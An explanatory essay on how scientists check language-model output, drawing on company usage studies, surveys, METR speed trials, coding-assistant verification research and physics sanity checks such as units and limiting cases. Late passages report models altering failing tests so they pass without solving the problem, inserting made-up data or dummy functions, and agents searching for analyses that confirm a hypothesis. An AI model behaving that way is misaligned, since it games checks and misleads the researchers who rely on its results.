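A finished paper shows little about what its author did with a language model's answers before using them. The companies that run the models have better records. Between September and November 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a study of how scientists use their models, combining usage logs with a survey.

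### Three companies' records

In the OpenAI study *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) sorted more than half a million messages by research activity, from 1,819 academic scientists who had signed up for a free ChatGPT research plan. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. After about a third of their requests, scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its answer. Within the same kind of task, they did this more often when the request called for more scientific expertise.

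OpenAI also surveyed 251 of the scientists. According to the Chinese news report *科学家拿AI干什么？* (Zhidongxi, 2026), 45.4% named the time needed to check and correct the output as a difficulty, making it the most common one.

Google's study, *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), started with a far larger dataset, about 15 million interactions between users of all kinds and Gemini, the company's language model. Software removed conversations unrelated to work, kept those from the occupations that include most researchers, and then picked out the scientific work. The first step also removed educational conversations. It might therefore have excluded doctoral students who asked Gemini to explain a method, although such students are the people most at risk of never acquiring a skill.

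More than 600 scientists answered Google's survey, and nearly half of them used AI every day. On average they estimated that it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. They also reported spending substantial time checking AI output and having a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions with its model, Claude. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), adds that the sessions took place on personal plans in August and September 2026, and the company also surveyed 528 researchers. Some sessions were ordinary chats, and others used Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of the chats and 48.1% of the Claude Code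 sessions, although Anthropic estimated that researchers spend only 27.6% of their time on it.

| Company | Usage data | People surveyed | Main findings about checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More than 580,000 messages from 1,819 scientists | 251 | Follow-up after about a third of requests; 45% named checking time as a difficulty |
| Google | The scientific part of about 15 million interactions | More than 600 | Scientists reported spending substantial time on verification |
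| Anthropic | 207,049 research sessions | 528 | Not one of the study's main topics |

The studies disagree about the most common use partly because they count differently. OpenAI averaged use across scientists, while Anthropic counted sessions, which gives heavy users more weight. Suppose one scientist opens 90 sessions, all for data analysis, and nine others open ten each, including one for data analysis. Data analysis then accounts for 55% of the sessions but only 19% of the average scientist's use. Some fields are heavy users. Computer scientists make up 4.3% of the world's researchers but accounted for 32.7% of the Claude Code research sessions, according to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026).

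All three companies nevertheless found scientists handing over to language models tasks such as reading papers, writing code and analysing data, which used to teach scientists what wrong results look like. How much this matters depends partly on what scientists do with the output.

### Watching researchers check

In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026) watched 15 researchers at work and asked them to think aloud, to capture behaviour that message logs miss, such as opening the original paper or frowning at a graph. Most were doctoral students, in fields from neuroscience to labour history. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, they used AI tools to explore literature close to their own subjects, judged the summaries and looked for new research questions.

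All 15 relied on signs of credibility, such as whether they knew the author's earlier work, how often others had cited a paper and where it had appeared. Eight also checked details by hand, often going over the same names, dates and citations several times. One read the abstract of each paper first to make sure the tool had not invented something or taken it out of context. Ten used AI only for tasks where a mistake would matter little.

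These checks catch different errors. Looking up a title reveals whether a reference is invented, but not whether a real paper is relevant to the claim. One neuroscience student had also run into irrelevant citations: "I'm sure that's a real citation, but there really is no connection." Recognising an author helps a reader judge a paper's likely quality, but not whether the tool has summarised it correctly. Reading the abstract helps with that, unless the abstract itself overstates the findings.

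One student's checking relied more on research experience. The student compared the number of data points and the size of the error bars in a set of plots with those in earlier projects. Gautam and colleagues point out that many of the doctoral students had begun their training before AI tools were widely available and had already learned to do research without them. The study therefore shows how people check when they acquired the skill first. An associate professor in the group doubted that students could judge whether the information they received was applicable.

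Gautam and colleagues write in their discussion that participants consistently verified each AI output. That seems too strong, because only eight of the 15 fell back on checking by hand. People may also check more carefully when a researcher is watching and has asked them to explain themselves. The team did not score the checks, so nobody knows how many errors the participants missed.

Scientists in other fields describe similar habits. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (2026) reports interviews with 17 natural, applied and social scientists. Several compared AI answers with the original publications. An early-career biologist limited their AI use while learning skills they hoped to teach future students. Another researcher asked whether a correct result was enough if the person who produced it had learned nothing. These scientists had themselves noticed the risk of deskilling,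 but the interviews cannot show whether the biologist's precaution worked.

### A follow-up message is not a check

The share of ChatGPT's answers that scientists check could be much lower or higher than the third that OpenAI's main finding seems to suggest. A chemist who asks for a shorter paragraph sends a follow-up without checking anything. If she compares a melting point with a handbook and finds it correct, she has checked the answer, but the log doesn't record it.

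The rates for different activities suggest that many follow-ups are about wording. According to Zhidongxi, scientists followed up on 38% of their requests for help with writing and communication, compared with 34% each for research software and for analysing evidence and theory. If most follow-ups were tests of correctness, software and analysis would probably have the highest rates, since a mistake there can change a result.

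Even when a scientist asks for a check, it may be a weak one, because a question like "Are you sure?" has the same model review its own work. The model may find a slip, but it may also repeat a mistaken assumption, and the scientist gets little practice at finding the fault.

The link with expertise is more encouraging, because scientists may be paying closer attention where an error is harder to spot. Indiscriminate automation bias would have the opposite effect. But demanding requests are also harder to state clearly, so the first answer may miss the point more often, and the messages would look the same in either case.

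The survey result is ambiguous too, because fewer complaints about checking time could mean that people have stopped checking. The 45% who complained presumably do some checking, but the other 55% could include people who check quickly, people who check slowly without minding, and people who hardly check at all.

Changing a model's output does not prove that someone has understood it. In a pilot, Anthropic (2026) let three outside groups study roughly 250,000 conversations between Claude and its users, not only scientists. A Stanford University laboratory found that people usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word, and that they set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations. But they varied in how much they understood and learned from the output.

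### Messages that nobody reads

To protect privacy, the researchers at OpenAI did not read the messages. They had software sort them and looked only at the totals. Critics point out in the Chinese report *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) that, as a result, no person could confirm that the software had sorted these messages correctly.

Small sorting errors can distort the totals a good deal. If a type of message has a true share *p*, and the software recognises a fraction *s* of such messages but also mislabels a fraction *f* of all the others, the share it reports is

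*r* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

Suppose that 10% of messages are requests for a check. Software that recognises 90% of them and mislabels 10% of the rest would report a share of 18% (9% correctly labelled and 9% mislabelled), nearly twice the true figure. These error rates are invented, but they show how a classifier that is right nine times out of ten can still greatly overestimate how often an uncommon request occurs.

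Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its own tool, which has Claude answer a question about each conversation and then groups the answers. The wording of the question can lead to misleading categories, and these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the original conversations. Anthropic's staff revise their questions over several weeks. The outside groups could not, so they tested theirs on a public collection of conversations they could read. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on the real data, because the public collection contains more casual and creative chat.

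For these reasons, small differences, such as the one between 38% and 34%, are less reliable than large ones. The companies' broad finding that scientists use language models heavily for reading, writing and analysis would hold even with a fair amount of mislabelling.

### Volunteers and company authors

The scientists in OpenAI's study had all applied for a ChatGPT plan, so people who distrust AI or have no use for it are missing. Only about one in seven of the applicants is in the survey. Among the 250 who answered the question, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but this is little evidence about scientists in general. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) adds that the question was about an imagined discovery and did not measure actual acceleration. Anthropic's sample covers personal plans, so it leaves out scientists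 who use Claude through an account that their university or employer pays for.

Selection bias could skew the evidence on checking in either direction. Enthusiasts may trust the tool too much, or they may know its faults better than occasional users do. OpenAI's data cannot show which is true because they include no comparable group of sceptics.

The companies also have a commercial interest in the results. OpenAI's study has three authors, all of whom work for the company, one as a paid contractor while at the University of California, Berkeley. Google's study includes academics from several universities, but Google and Google DeepMind staff led it. These ties don't make the figures false, and the companies did publish some unflattering ones, including the complaints about checking. Their interests probably have more effect on which questions they study, since a company selling an assistant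 has much more reason to ask how much time it saves than what its customers can no longer do without it.

Letting outsiders choose the questions is a partial remedy. In Anthropic's pilot, the three groups designed their own studies and were free to publish findings the company disliked, but they saw only categories and percentages.

### The paper that MIT disowned

Studies done independently of the AI companies can also be unreliable. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released a paper called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described 1,018 scientists in the materials laboratory of a large, unnamed American company, which had supposedly introduced an AI tool to its research teams in random order. The tool proposed new materials, and the scientists decided which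 to test. Those with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents.

The paper would have been important evidence about deskilling. It reported that the best scientists nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little, because the best could tell promising suggestions from useless ones and the others wasted time on false leads. It also reported that 82% of the scientists became less satisfied with their work, partly because they felt their skills were going to waste. Newspapers covered the findings, and the prominent MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised the work.

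According to the Wall Street Journal, a computer scientist with experience in materials science asked Acemoglu and Autor in January 2025 how the technology worked, and how a laboratory he had never heard of could have made such gains. They could not resolve his doubts and took them to MIT, which opened a review. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper's withdrawal. It did not publish the details of its findings, citing student privacy.

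The reader who raised the alarm knew the field well enough to find the story implausible without needing to rerun the statistics, much as the critics of the cancer microbiome study knew which organisms live in people. Many earlier readers were economists, who could judge the study's design but not whether such a laboratory was likely to exist.

People with good judgement may still gain most from AI suggestions, but this paper is no longer evidence that they do. The company studies are more credible because nobody doubts that the messages exist and three companies have published broadly compatible results. But outsiders cannot inspect their raw data either, so it would be a mistake to rely heavily on any single figure until someone else can reproduce it.

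### Felt speed and measured speed

Even honest, well-informed people can misjudge how much a tool helps them. OpenAI asked scientists how long their work would take without AI if the quality were the same. They estimated about 1.9 times as long overall, ranging from 1.35 times for research administration to 2.83 times for research software, according to Zhidongxi. Google's figure of seven hours saved a week would agree with the overall estimate if scientists worked with AI for about eight hours a week, since that work would otherwise take 15. But both figures depend on people imagining how long their work would have taken without AI, so they could share the same bias.

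METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared developers' impressions of how AI affected their speed with measured times in a 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen software developers worked on 246 tasks in large projects that they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to shorten their work by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI.

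The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from about 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain. The developers were also not scientists, and they were working on code they already knew well, which left less for a model to add. A biologist writing a short script in an unfamiliar language has much more to gain from a model.

The slowdown also does not describe current tools. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that developers returning from the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, while new recruits finished 4% faster. Both confidence intervals included zero effect. METR considered these estimates unreliable and thought they probably understated the speedup, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do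 without AI. If AI halves the time for some tasks and makes no difference to others, and developers submit only the others, the experiment will find no benefit.

METR has since done a preliminary analysis of Claude Code conversations, which Anthropic describes, comparing how long tasks took with Claude's estimates of how long they would have taken without AI. Newer models appear to save considerably more time than older ones. To test the method, METR compared Claude's estimates with known completion times from an earlier developer study and found a correlation. This supports comparisons between models more than it supports any particular saving. If Claude's estimates were two, four and six hours for tasks that took one, two and three, the correlation would be perfect, but every estimated speed-up would be twice the true one.

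The lasting result of the 2025 trial is that experienced people misjudged whether a tool had helped or hindered them, even just after using it. Scientists' estimates of their time savings today may be more accurate, because the savings are probably larger. Their reports of how carefully they check, including in surveys about checking generated code, deserve at least as much caution. People can correct an impression of speed by looking at a clock, but they get no such feedback from an error that nobody noticed.

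Saved time is also a poor guide to skill, because scientists finish sooner whether they have stopped checking or learned to check efficiently. OpenAI tried to deal with this by asking about work of equal quality, but respondents had to judge the quality themselves.

### Testing with the AI switched off

None of the three companies tested what scientists can do without AI, and their logs could not show it. Suppose two ecologists ask Claude to fit the same statistical model and both accept the answer, but only one could have fitted it herself and noticed a bad result. Their sessions might be identical, and if the more capable ecologist's skill faded over the next five years, her sessions might not change.

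METR's 2025 trial comes closest to being an exception, because the developers in it did about half of their tasks without AI. But it measured how long the tasks took, not how well the developers found errors, and it had no record of how they had worked before they first used AI. Repeating such a trial with the same people over several years could show whether their unaided work was getting worse.

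Anthropic surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in early 2026 as the first stage of a study that includes a randomised experiment, in which some researchers receive access to Claude Code. The study's stated aim is to measure how this access affects research productivity. The experiment could also measure deskilling if every participant looked for planted errors in a finished analysis, without AI, at the beginning and end. The main difficulty, as in a trial with doctoral students, would be keeping the comparison group from using AI.

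METR's second experiment suggests another obstacle, because the developers who did not take part were those who dislike working without AI. They have not necessarily lost the ability to do so, but they are the people whose unaided skill a researcher would most want to measure.

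## Whether scientists can check code written by AI

Scientists can run generated code, which they can't do with a generated summary, but a successful run shows only that the computer could follow the instructions. Code from a language model usually runs, and it has the same familiar function names and tidy comments whether the analysis is right or wrong. Scientists usually can't compare the output with the correct answer, as a teacher can with a student's work, because nobody knows the answer yet.

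### A merge that adds ten rows

Suppose a researcher has a table of 100 patients with the result of a blood test. Ninety patients have a value of 20 and ten have a value of 50, so the mean is

(90 × 20 + 10 × 50) / 100 = 23.

She asks a coding assistant to add each patient's clinic from a second table. The ten patients with high values have each attended two clinics, so the second table lists them twice. A standard merge creates a row for every match, which gives these patients two rows each. The merged table has 110 rows, and the mean is now

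(90 × 20 + 20 × 50) / 110 ≈ 25.5.

The program gives no error message because merges are supposed to work this way. Reading the code may not help either, since the merge line is what a textbook would recommend and the problem is in the second table.

Someone glancing at a plot could easily miss the error. In a bar chart, the bar at 50 grows from 10 patients to 20, which looks wrong only to someone who remembers that it should be 10. A typical box plot doesn't change, because the median and both quartiles are still 20 and the extra points at 50 lie on top of the old ones.

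Counting the rows before and after the merge reveals the error. The count takes one line of code, but the researcher has to know that a merge can duplicate rows.

Other silent faults make the results look better, which gives people even less reason to search for them. One is data leakage, in which information from the data reserved for testing a predictive model gets into its training. *scicode-lint* cites a 2023 review that documented leakage affecting 329 papers in 17 fields, so people make such mistakes without AI too.

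### Errors in the chat logs

In her interviews with 14 researchers, O'Brien also asked how they decided whether generated code was acceptable. Ten of them gave her logs of their conversations with language models, and another demonstrated his coding assistant for her.

Eleven of the 14 ran the code and inspected the output. Several read the code line by line. Four relied partly on the model's own explanation, which is not an independent check on its code. One of these four accepted an unfamiliar function because "it gave a good paragraph about it".

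Most of the researchers were confident that they could catch mistakes, but the logs and interviews revealed three that had got past them:

- A doctoral student in psychology asked ChatGPT to turn the methods section of a paper into code for processing a signal. The code smoothed the signal over a window twice as long as it should have been. It also contained a block with the comment "merge close bursts" that merged nothing. The student accepted the code and noticed nothing odd until O'Brien asked about it.
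- A research assistant with one year of programming experience had inherited a script of more than 1,000 lines for an online experiment, and asked ChatGPT which of two attention checks to use. It recommended one for its coding style and error handling. But the two checks treated participants differently. One told them to turn up the volume and try again, while the other didn't mention volume and let them continue after up to two more attempts.
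- A postdoctoral researcher asked ChatGPT to add a feature to about 250 lines of code that controlled a camera. The new version lacked the instructions that turned the cameras on, and they recorded nothing overnight.

The postdoc discovered the third error the next day because the recording was empty. The other two errors would have left normal-looking data. In the second case, ChatGPT also answered a question about experimental design as if it were about programming style, and a newcomer who could barely read the script was in a poor position to notice.

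O'Brien had not set out to find missed errors and could not estimate how common they are. For comparison, she cites a study by Kabir and colleagues in which moderately experienced programmers missed the mistakes in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time.

### Feeling productive

In the summer of 2025, O'Brien and colleagues surveyed 868 scientists who program. Those who used AI tools rated their agreement with statements such as "I am more productive when using this tool", and the researchers averaged the ratings into a score.

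The best single predictor of this score was how many lines of generated code people typically accepted at once (r = 0.31), which explained about 10% of the variation. One of the statements in the score was about producing more lines of code, but leaving it out only lowered the correlation to 0.28. Scientists also tended to feel more productive if they had less programming experience or made less use of practices such as testing and code review.

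O'Brien and colleagues suggest that scientists may judge their productivity by how much code they generate rather than how much they have validated. More innocent explanations are that beginners may gain the most from these tools, and that some people accept a long draft intending to rewrite it. The survey did not measure whether anyone's code was correct. Still, someone who accepts 100 lines at once has much more to check than someone who accepts five, and people feel they have made progress before they have checked the code.

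Some scientists avoid AI programming tools because they fear losing skills or never gaining them. Of 210 scientists who explained why they didn't regularly use AI for programming, 45 gave such a reason. One wrote, "I will not learn it well if the answer is generated for me."

### What scientists report doing

The same survey asked AI users to describe one recent task and how they decided the result was acceptable. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed the 527 accounts, of which 506 were clear enough to classify. Many described more than one kind of check.

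| How they judged the result | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Used their knowledge of the subject or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the output with a known or earlier result | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked the AI to explain | 2.8% |
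| Asked a colleague | 2.0% |
| Checked the mathematics by hand | 1.2% |

Running the code, by far the most common check, would not have caught the duplicated patients. Inspecting the output would have caught them only if the researcher looked at the number of rows. Comparing the result with a known answer would have been much more reliable, but few accounts mention it.

A quick look is sometimes enough, as when a scientist asks for different colours in a graph. But the most common task was preparing data, where a wrong result often looks fine. Of the 121 accounts of such work, 26 mentioned no check except running the code. Other scientists were more careful, including one who made two small files for which the correct result was obvious and ran the code on those first.

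Debugging is harder to judge because a program that no longer produces an error message may be fixed, or it may now skip the step that caused the error. In 31 of 88 accounts, running the repaired code was the only check.

These figures are minimums, because people don't mention everything they do. They also describe practice more than ability, since a scientist who didn't write a test may have known how but seen no need for one. Almost all the respondents worked in the United States, 62% mainly used ChatGPT, and few used agents that run and repair their own code. O'Brien and colleagues write that the findings describe "a moment in computing that is already past".

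### Confidence in one's own checking

Respondents also rated how confident they were in evaluating the AI's output. O'Brien and colleagues found no reliable link between this confidence and either the checks people reported or the number of checks (*r* = 0.05), even though someone who has read the code and compared its output with a known result has better grounds for confidence than someone who has only run it. People tended to be more confident if they trusted the tool to do the task (*r* = 0.33) or believed they could do it alone (*r* = 0.30).

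Any survey that asks scientists whether they can judge AI-written code may confuse skill at checking with trust in the tool. Two people might both answer "very confident", one because she tested the code on data with a known answer and the other because ChatGPT's code has always worked for him. If trust in the tools grows as they improve, scientists could become more confident in their checking while doing less of it.

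The study did not measure whether anyone's checks worked, so the result does not prove that confident people check badly. An experienced programmer who "inspects the output" may see far more than a beginner who does the same. But beginners have particular reason for caution. Respondents with less than about four years of programming experience tended to be more confident in the tool than in themselves, so they relied on it more than experienced programmers did and were less able to work without it.

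### Experiments with known errors

Researchers who know where the errors are can measure how well people find them. In the World Bank coding test that Ferman and Finamor used, hardly anyone realised that the 99s in the data stood for missing scores. Among applicants who had shown they could run a regression, only 7.8% noticed when the result was what they expected, and an unexpected result raised that share by about 1.4 percentage points.

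Even the better programmers rarely caught the error. Applicants who scored above the median on the first questions caught it 9.6% of the time, compared with 3.9% for the rest. Nearly all the applicants had a master's degree or were studying for one, but nobody had told them there was an error to find.

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 288 researchers into 103 teams and gave each team seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science study, look for coding errors and suggest further analyses. The organisers already knew of errors in the studies, including wrongly merged datasets. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and others let ChatGPT lead with minimal guidance.

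The teams without AI and those with an assistant reproduced results at similar rates, 94% and 91%. But *Comparing human-only, AI-assisted and AI-led teams*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the teams without AI found 0.7 more major errors per team than those with an assistant, and 1.1 more than those led by ChatGPT. Seven hours is too short a time to lose a skill, so this was not deskilling. The assistant may have taken up time or attention that the teams without AI spent on the code.

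These events took place in 2024, when ChatGPT was much weaker, and the teams it led reproduced only 37% of results. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents Claude Code and Codex can now reproduce a large share of findings, with Claude Code well ahead. A modern assistant would probably find more of the errors itself, but it is unclear whether the people using it would look for errors as hard as the teams without AI did.

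People who cannot read code have to judge an analysis from a description of it. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested how well ten marketing and sales professionals could do this. They warned the participants repeatedly that the AI made mistakes and offered a bonus to those who found the most. In one task, the AI was supposed to examine prices from $800 to $1,200 but tried only $1,000, and five of the ten noticed. When other participants saw a similar explanation divided into clear steps, eight of nine noticed, but this layout did little to help them notice most other flaws.

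Participants found it easier to spot a faulty step than a missing one. The sample was small and included no scientists, but the duplicated patients are hard to notice for the same reason. A reader can see the line that merges the tables, but nothing in the code shows that a row count should have followed it.

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a much larger study, in which researchers inserted small bugs into AI-generated code for students. The 917 students succeeded in about 90% of all 2,636 sessions, including those without an inserted bug. A programming exercise also has a right answer to aim for, which research code does not, so their success is weak evidence of how well scientists can check such code. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, engineers who had used AI did worse at finding faults, but that trial did not test scientists either.

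Nobody seems to have given working scientists AI-written research code with planted errors and counted how many they found.

### Agents that carry out whole analyses

Checking becomes harder when an agent writes the code, runs it, interprets the output and tries again without a person choosing each step. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports the first results of the company's survey of social scientists. By early 2026, 81% of respondents had used AI in their research, but only 20% used coding agents more than once a week. Of these regular users, 97% had AI write code for them.

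Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used agents regularly, more than twice the rate among tenured professors. Use was therefore highest among people who have had the least time to learn what a wrong result looks like. Agent users had posted about half a working paper more in the previous six months, or roughly 75% more, than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage, but they had not submitted more papers to journals. Agents may speed up starting a project more than getting it right, or the extra papers may not have been ready to submit. The survey did not measure quality, and its respondents had volunteered for a study that offered access to Claude.

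Experts' verdicts on agents' work are fairly favourable but inconsistent. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), people with doctoral-level training in statistics reviewed 40 analyses without knowing that an agent had written them. At least two of the three reviewers found no major error in 31 of the analyses (78%). But the reviewers often disagreed, and their agreement was only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When experts disagree this much about what counts as a major error, it is hard to measure how well a scientist checks an agent's work.

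Some faults in code cannot be seen without detailed knowledge of the data. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) examined why Claude Code and Codex sometimes failed to match the published results of a social science study. The persistent mismatches the researchers inspected mostly came from choices that the original study had not documented. For example, the 1996 survey data used 999,996 for people who had not given their household income. If one person in 100 has this code and the other 99 have an average income of 30,000, treating the code as a real income raises the average to about 39,700.

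The original study's script showed how it had handled the code, but the paper and its supplement did not. Agents without the script had to guess, and the number of people in the analysis varied by up to about 1,000 between runs. A reviewer could not tell which version was right, even by reading every line an agent had written.

Scientists also cannot tell from the final code what else an agent tried. Alizadeh and colleagues found that subtle changes in the wording of a request could lead agents to search for an analysis that confirmed a hypothesis. Every line of such an analysis could be correct, but the conclusion could still depend on which analysis the agent chose.

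### Tests written by AI

Agents can also do much of the checking. A unit test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program on an input with a known answer and reports any mismatch. Scientists have never written many of them, and only 28.7% of the people in O'Brien's analysis of accounts used them regularly. An agent can write dozens in minutes and rerun them after every change. In *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science*, Bridgeford, Campbell and colleagues (2025) consider AI exceptionally good at thinking of unusual inputs that a person might forget, such as malformed data or extreme values.

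AI reviewers also find errors that people overlook. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of statistical analyses. The AI caught several errors that the human reviewers had all missed, in which code ran without error messages but calculated the wrong quantity. One analysis had used simulated data instead of real data, which made its main measure of fit meaningless. Others had loaded their data in reverse chronological order. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists who assessed reviews of papers in Nature-family journals repeatedly praised the AI reviewers for examining the code. One thought the AI had beaten the human reviewers only in this respect.

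For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. He did not count false alarms, which somebody would have to investigate.

There is a good case that AI now checks routine code better than most scientists ever did, partly because they did so little checking. But an agent can build the same mistake into both the code and its test. If it assumes that the clinic table lists each patient once, it may test the merge on three invented patients, each listed once. The test passes, but the real table still produces 110 rows. The agent might also run the program on the real data, get a mean of 25.5, and write a test requiring the mean to stay at 25.5. If somebody later removes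 the duplicates, the program will produce the correct mean of 23 and fail the test.

Tests therefore change which kinds of error remain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project starts with 20 errors, of which 14 are slips, such as a wrong sign, and six are misunderstandings of the data. If the tests catch 90% of the slips and none of the misunderstandings, about 7.4 errors remain, six of them misunderstandings. The code is much better, but only someone who knows the data is likely to notice most of the remaining errors. If real projects roughly follow this pattern, losing familiarity with the data may do much more harm than losing the ability to spot slips.

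The tests can also be wrong. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined a codebase written entirely by AI. On 15 of 105 occasions when Claude wrote code, it introduced an error that was corrected before the code was saved to the project's permanent history. Eight of these errors were in the tests and four were in the program. In the other three cases, a correct change to the program had left the tests out of date. The count includes only errors that were found, so it would miss a misunderstanding shared by the program and its test.

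Changing a failing test is often the right response, so it is easy to miss the cases where it is wrong. Bridgeford and colleagues warn that models often alter tests to make them pass without solving the problem. Models may also insert made-up data or dummy functions, producing what the researchers call "paper tests".

### Advice for scientists who use coding assistants

Bridgeford and colleagues recommend deciding what the code should do, and writing tests for it, before asking an AI for the code. They also advise scientists to become fluent in at least one programming language, read what the AI produces, and make changes in small steps. This advice comes from experience, not trials, but writing the tests first makes sense. A scientist who works out the right answer for a small table with duplicates before the AI starts will not copy the AI's assumption that there are none. She still has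 to think of duplicates herself, or ask the AI what could go wrong and recognise that duplicates matter.

*Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), a study of automated decision-making, describes a more elaborate procedure. AI agents wrote the study's experiment and analysis scripts. Before running any script on the results, the researchers tested it on positive and negative controls, which are cases where it should and should not find something. They also reviewed each design and used software to compare every number in the paper with the original records. These checks caught two errors, including a statistic that counted decisions made when the player in a game had no ammunition.

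Testing a script before seeing the results also keeps the answer from swaying researchers. Ferman and Finamor's applicants were less likely to catch an error when it gave the expected answer.

In The Transmitter's *Should neuroscientists ‘vibe code’?*, Ben Dichter argues that every line of code in a project should belong to a named person who can defend its logic and assumptions, and that laboratories should record their prompts and model versions. Dichter runs a consulting company for neuroscience software and AI, so he has a commercial interest in laboratories valuing such expertise. Under his rule, the psychology student would have had to explain the block that merged nothing. But following it would take far more checking than scientists report doing, since fewer than one in five of the accounts O'Brien and colleagues analysed mentioned reading the code at all. The rule will be even harder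 to follow when an agent writes thousands of lines in an afternoon.

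## The checks that expose a wrong result, and the skills they need

Few scientists read every line of the code an AI system writes for them, but they can test a result without reading the code. Physicists and engineers have a few quick checks that compare the result with something the scientist already knows. Different checks therefore need different knowledge and catch different mistakes.

A small grain of quartz sinking through still water shows how they work. The grain soon reaches a steady speed, which Stokes' law gives as

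*v* = 2(*ρ*p − *ρ*f)*gr*²/9*μ*.

Here *ρ*p is the density of the grain (2,650 kilograms per cubic metre), *ρ*f is the density of water (1,000), *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared), *r* is the grain's radius, and *μ* is the viscosity of water (0.001 kilograms per metre per second). A grain with a radius of 10 micrometres (μm) sinks at 0.36 millimetres per second (mm/s).

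Suppose a program contains one of three mistakes: *r* instead of *r*², a plus sign instead of the minus, or 9/2 instead of 2/9.

### Units and limiting cases

The two sides of an equation must have the same units. In the correct formula, density times *g* times *r*² has units of kilograms per second squared. Dividing by viscosity leaves metres per second, which is a unit of speed. With *r* in place of *r*², the division leaves "per second", which is not a unit of speed, so the formula must be wrong.

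The other two mistakes pass this check, because switching between plus and minus doesn't change the units and 9/2 has no units. The check also doesn't test the values people enter. Reference tables often list the viscosity of water as 1 millipascal-second, and a user who types 1 instead of 0.001 gets a speed a thousand times too low from a correct formula. It doesn't help much with count data either, such as the sequencing reads in the cancer microbiome study.

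The checker can find the wrong sign by trying a limiting case, a special or extreme situation in which the answer is obvious. A grain with the same density as water would neither sink nor rise, so the correct formula gives a speed of zero. The formula with a plus sign gives 0.44 mm/s.

The algebra here is easy, and the skill is in choosing which case to check. Letting the radius shrink to zero is also a limiting case, but it would miss the wrong sign because the incorrect formula also gives zero. Similarly, the formula for a weight on a spring looks fine at every frequency except the resonant one, so only someone who thinks of resonance will find the problem.

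### The size of the answer

Writing 9/2 instead of 2/9 multiplies every speed by 81/4, or about 20. The units are still right, and the formula still gives zero speed for a grain as dense as water. The only sign of the error is the calculated sinking speed of the example grain, which is now 7.3 mm/s.

A settling speed of 7.3 mm/s for this silt grain looks wrong only to someone with a rough idea of the right answer. The grain should take about four and a half minutes to sink through 10 cm of water, but at 7.3 mm/s it would take 14 seconds. Anyone who has watched a jar of muddy water clear would probably doubt the 14 seconds, but someone who has only seen settling speeds on a screen has nothing to compare it with.

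An order-of-magnitude check catches errors of a factor of ten or more but often misses smaller ones. The wrong sign, for example, gives 0.80 mm/s, which is believable but about twice the true speed. Entering the grain's diameter instead of its radius gives 1.4 mm/s, which is also believable, and checking units or limiting cases cannot reveal that mistake.

| Mistake | Computed speed | Units | Equal densities | Rough size |
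|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 mm/s | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| *r* for *r*² | "36", not a speed | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Plus for minus | 0.80 mm/s | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 9/2 for 2/9 | 7.3 mm/s | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Diameter entered as the radius | 1.4 mm/s | Pass | Pass | Probably pass |

### Quantities that must stay the same

Energy, momentum and mass do not appear from nowhere, so a result that creates or destroys them is wrong. A grain sinking at a steady speed gains no kinetic energy. All the energy that gravity supplies must therefore go into the water as heat, through drag. For a slow sphere the drag is 6π*μrv*, and it should equal the grain's weight minus the buoyancy of the water:

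6π*μrv* = (4/3)π*r*³(*ρ*p − *ρ*f)*g*.

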